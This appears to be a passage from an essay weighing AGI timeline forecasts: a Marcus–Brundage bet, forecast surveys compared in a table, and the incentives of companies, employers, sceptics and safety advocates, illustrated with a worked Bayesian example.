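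The Riemann proof only partly fits the list. Alpöge guided Claude, so the proof doesn't meet the condition of little or no human involvement. It shows how well models now write in Lean, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the last task on the list is to translate proofs that other people have written. The suggested test is to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all correctly.

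Zvi thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027, but he also says AI is still "remarkably bad" at writing. This matters for the bet because Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks. Failing to produce the books, the screenplays and the unaided discoveries would be enough, even if AI did everything else. Marcus could therefore win while AI is taking over AI research, since training a better model doesn't require writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay.

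### Where forecasts stand, and what they are forecasts of

Kokotajlo's group has moved its predicted dates both earlier and later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a report in The Guardian, says that in January 2026 the group expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to follow around 2034. Marcus took the later dates as vindication, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027".

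The predicted dates then moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with this technology would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every mental task would arrive before 2028.

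METR's report on Anthropic was their main reason. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance. Such a surprise is a reason to revise the model, but also to doubt the measurement, and METR itself thought Anthropic's total speed-up might be as low as 1.3. Most of the group's simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

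Other surveys give much later dates. The table sets some of them beside the group's forecast:

| Forecast | What must exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes set tests including an exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that can also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
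| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The institute's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

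Some of these gaps come from differing definitions. A system that can do AI research may be unable to assemble a model car, so the forecasts for 2027 and 2032 could both be right. The two results from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers are harder to reconcile. A machine that does every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, yet the dates forecast for these two milestones are 69 years apart. This suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view and that the wording of the question strongly affected their answers.

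The gap between Kokotajlo's group and the institute's experts comes from a disagreement about how AI will develop, not from their definitions. The group thinks AI better than top experts at virtually every mental task may arrive before 2028, and such AI would easily meet the institute's definition. The institute asked its experts before METR's report came out, but one report is unlikely to account for a difference of more than twenty years.

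People who agree about test scores can still disagree about when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general AI can expect rapid gains on them and still expect general AI to take a long time.

### Who gains from a prediction

AI companies benefit when investors believe that general AI is near. Marcus wrote that scenarios like *AI 2027* are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their authors intend. But Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, which would cost those companies a lot.

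Employers also have reasons to exaggerate. Marcus uses the term "Klarna effect", after the Swedish payments company, for firms boasting that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehiring people. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that large employers were planning to add staff again, some because of AI's costs and limitations. A firm may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, so such announcements are poor evidence of what AI can do. Rehiring doesn't prove that the AI failed, since a growing firm may need more people even if its AI works well.

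Doubters also have a stake in the debate. The biographical note in Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* claims that nearly all his predictions about the limits of neural networks since 2001 "have held true". A writer whose reputation rests on that record has a reason not to admit that neural networks have overcome one of those limits. People who warn of catastrophe, for their part, gain readers and donors by being alarming. Many of them also know one another, and warnings from such a small circle are weaker evidence than the same number from strangers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two of the most prominent people raising the alarm in November, are married.

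People's motives affect how much we can learn from what they say. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a company is close to general AI. If its chief executive would announce that it was close 90% of the time when this was true and 80% when it wasn't, the announcement should raise our estimate only to 22%. If an employee with nothing to gain would report the same thing 50% of the time when it was true and 10% when it wasn't, her report should raise our estimate to 56%.

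If we would have heard an announcement whether or not its claim was true, the announcement isn't evidence that the claim is false. Motives also matter much less once other people can check the claim. Anthropic gained enormously from the Riemann proof, but volunteers could run the code without trusting Anthropic. They would have had to take the company's word about the evidence it removed from METR's report.
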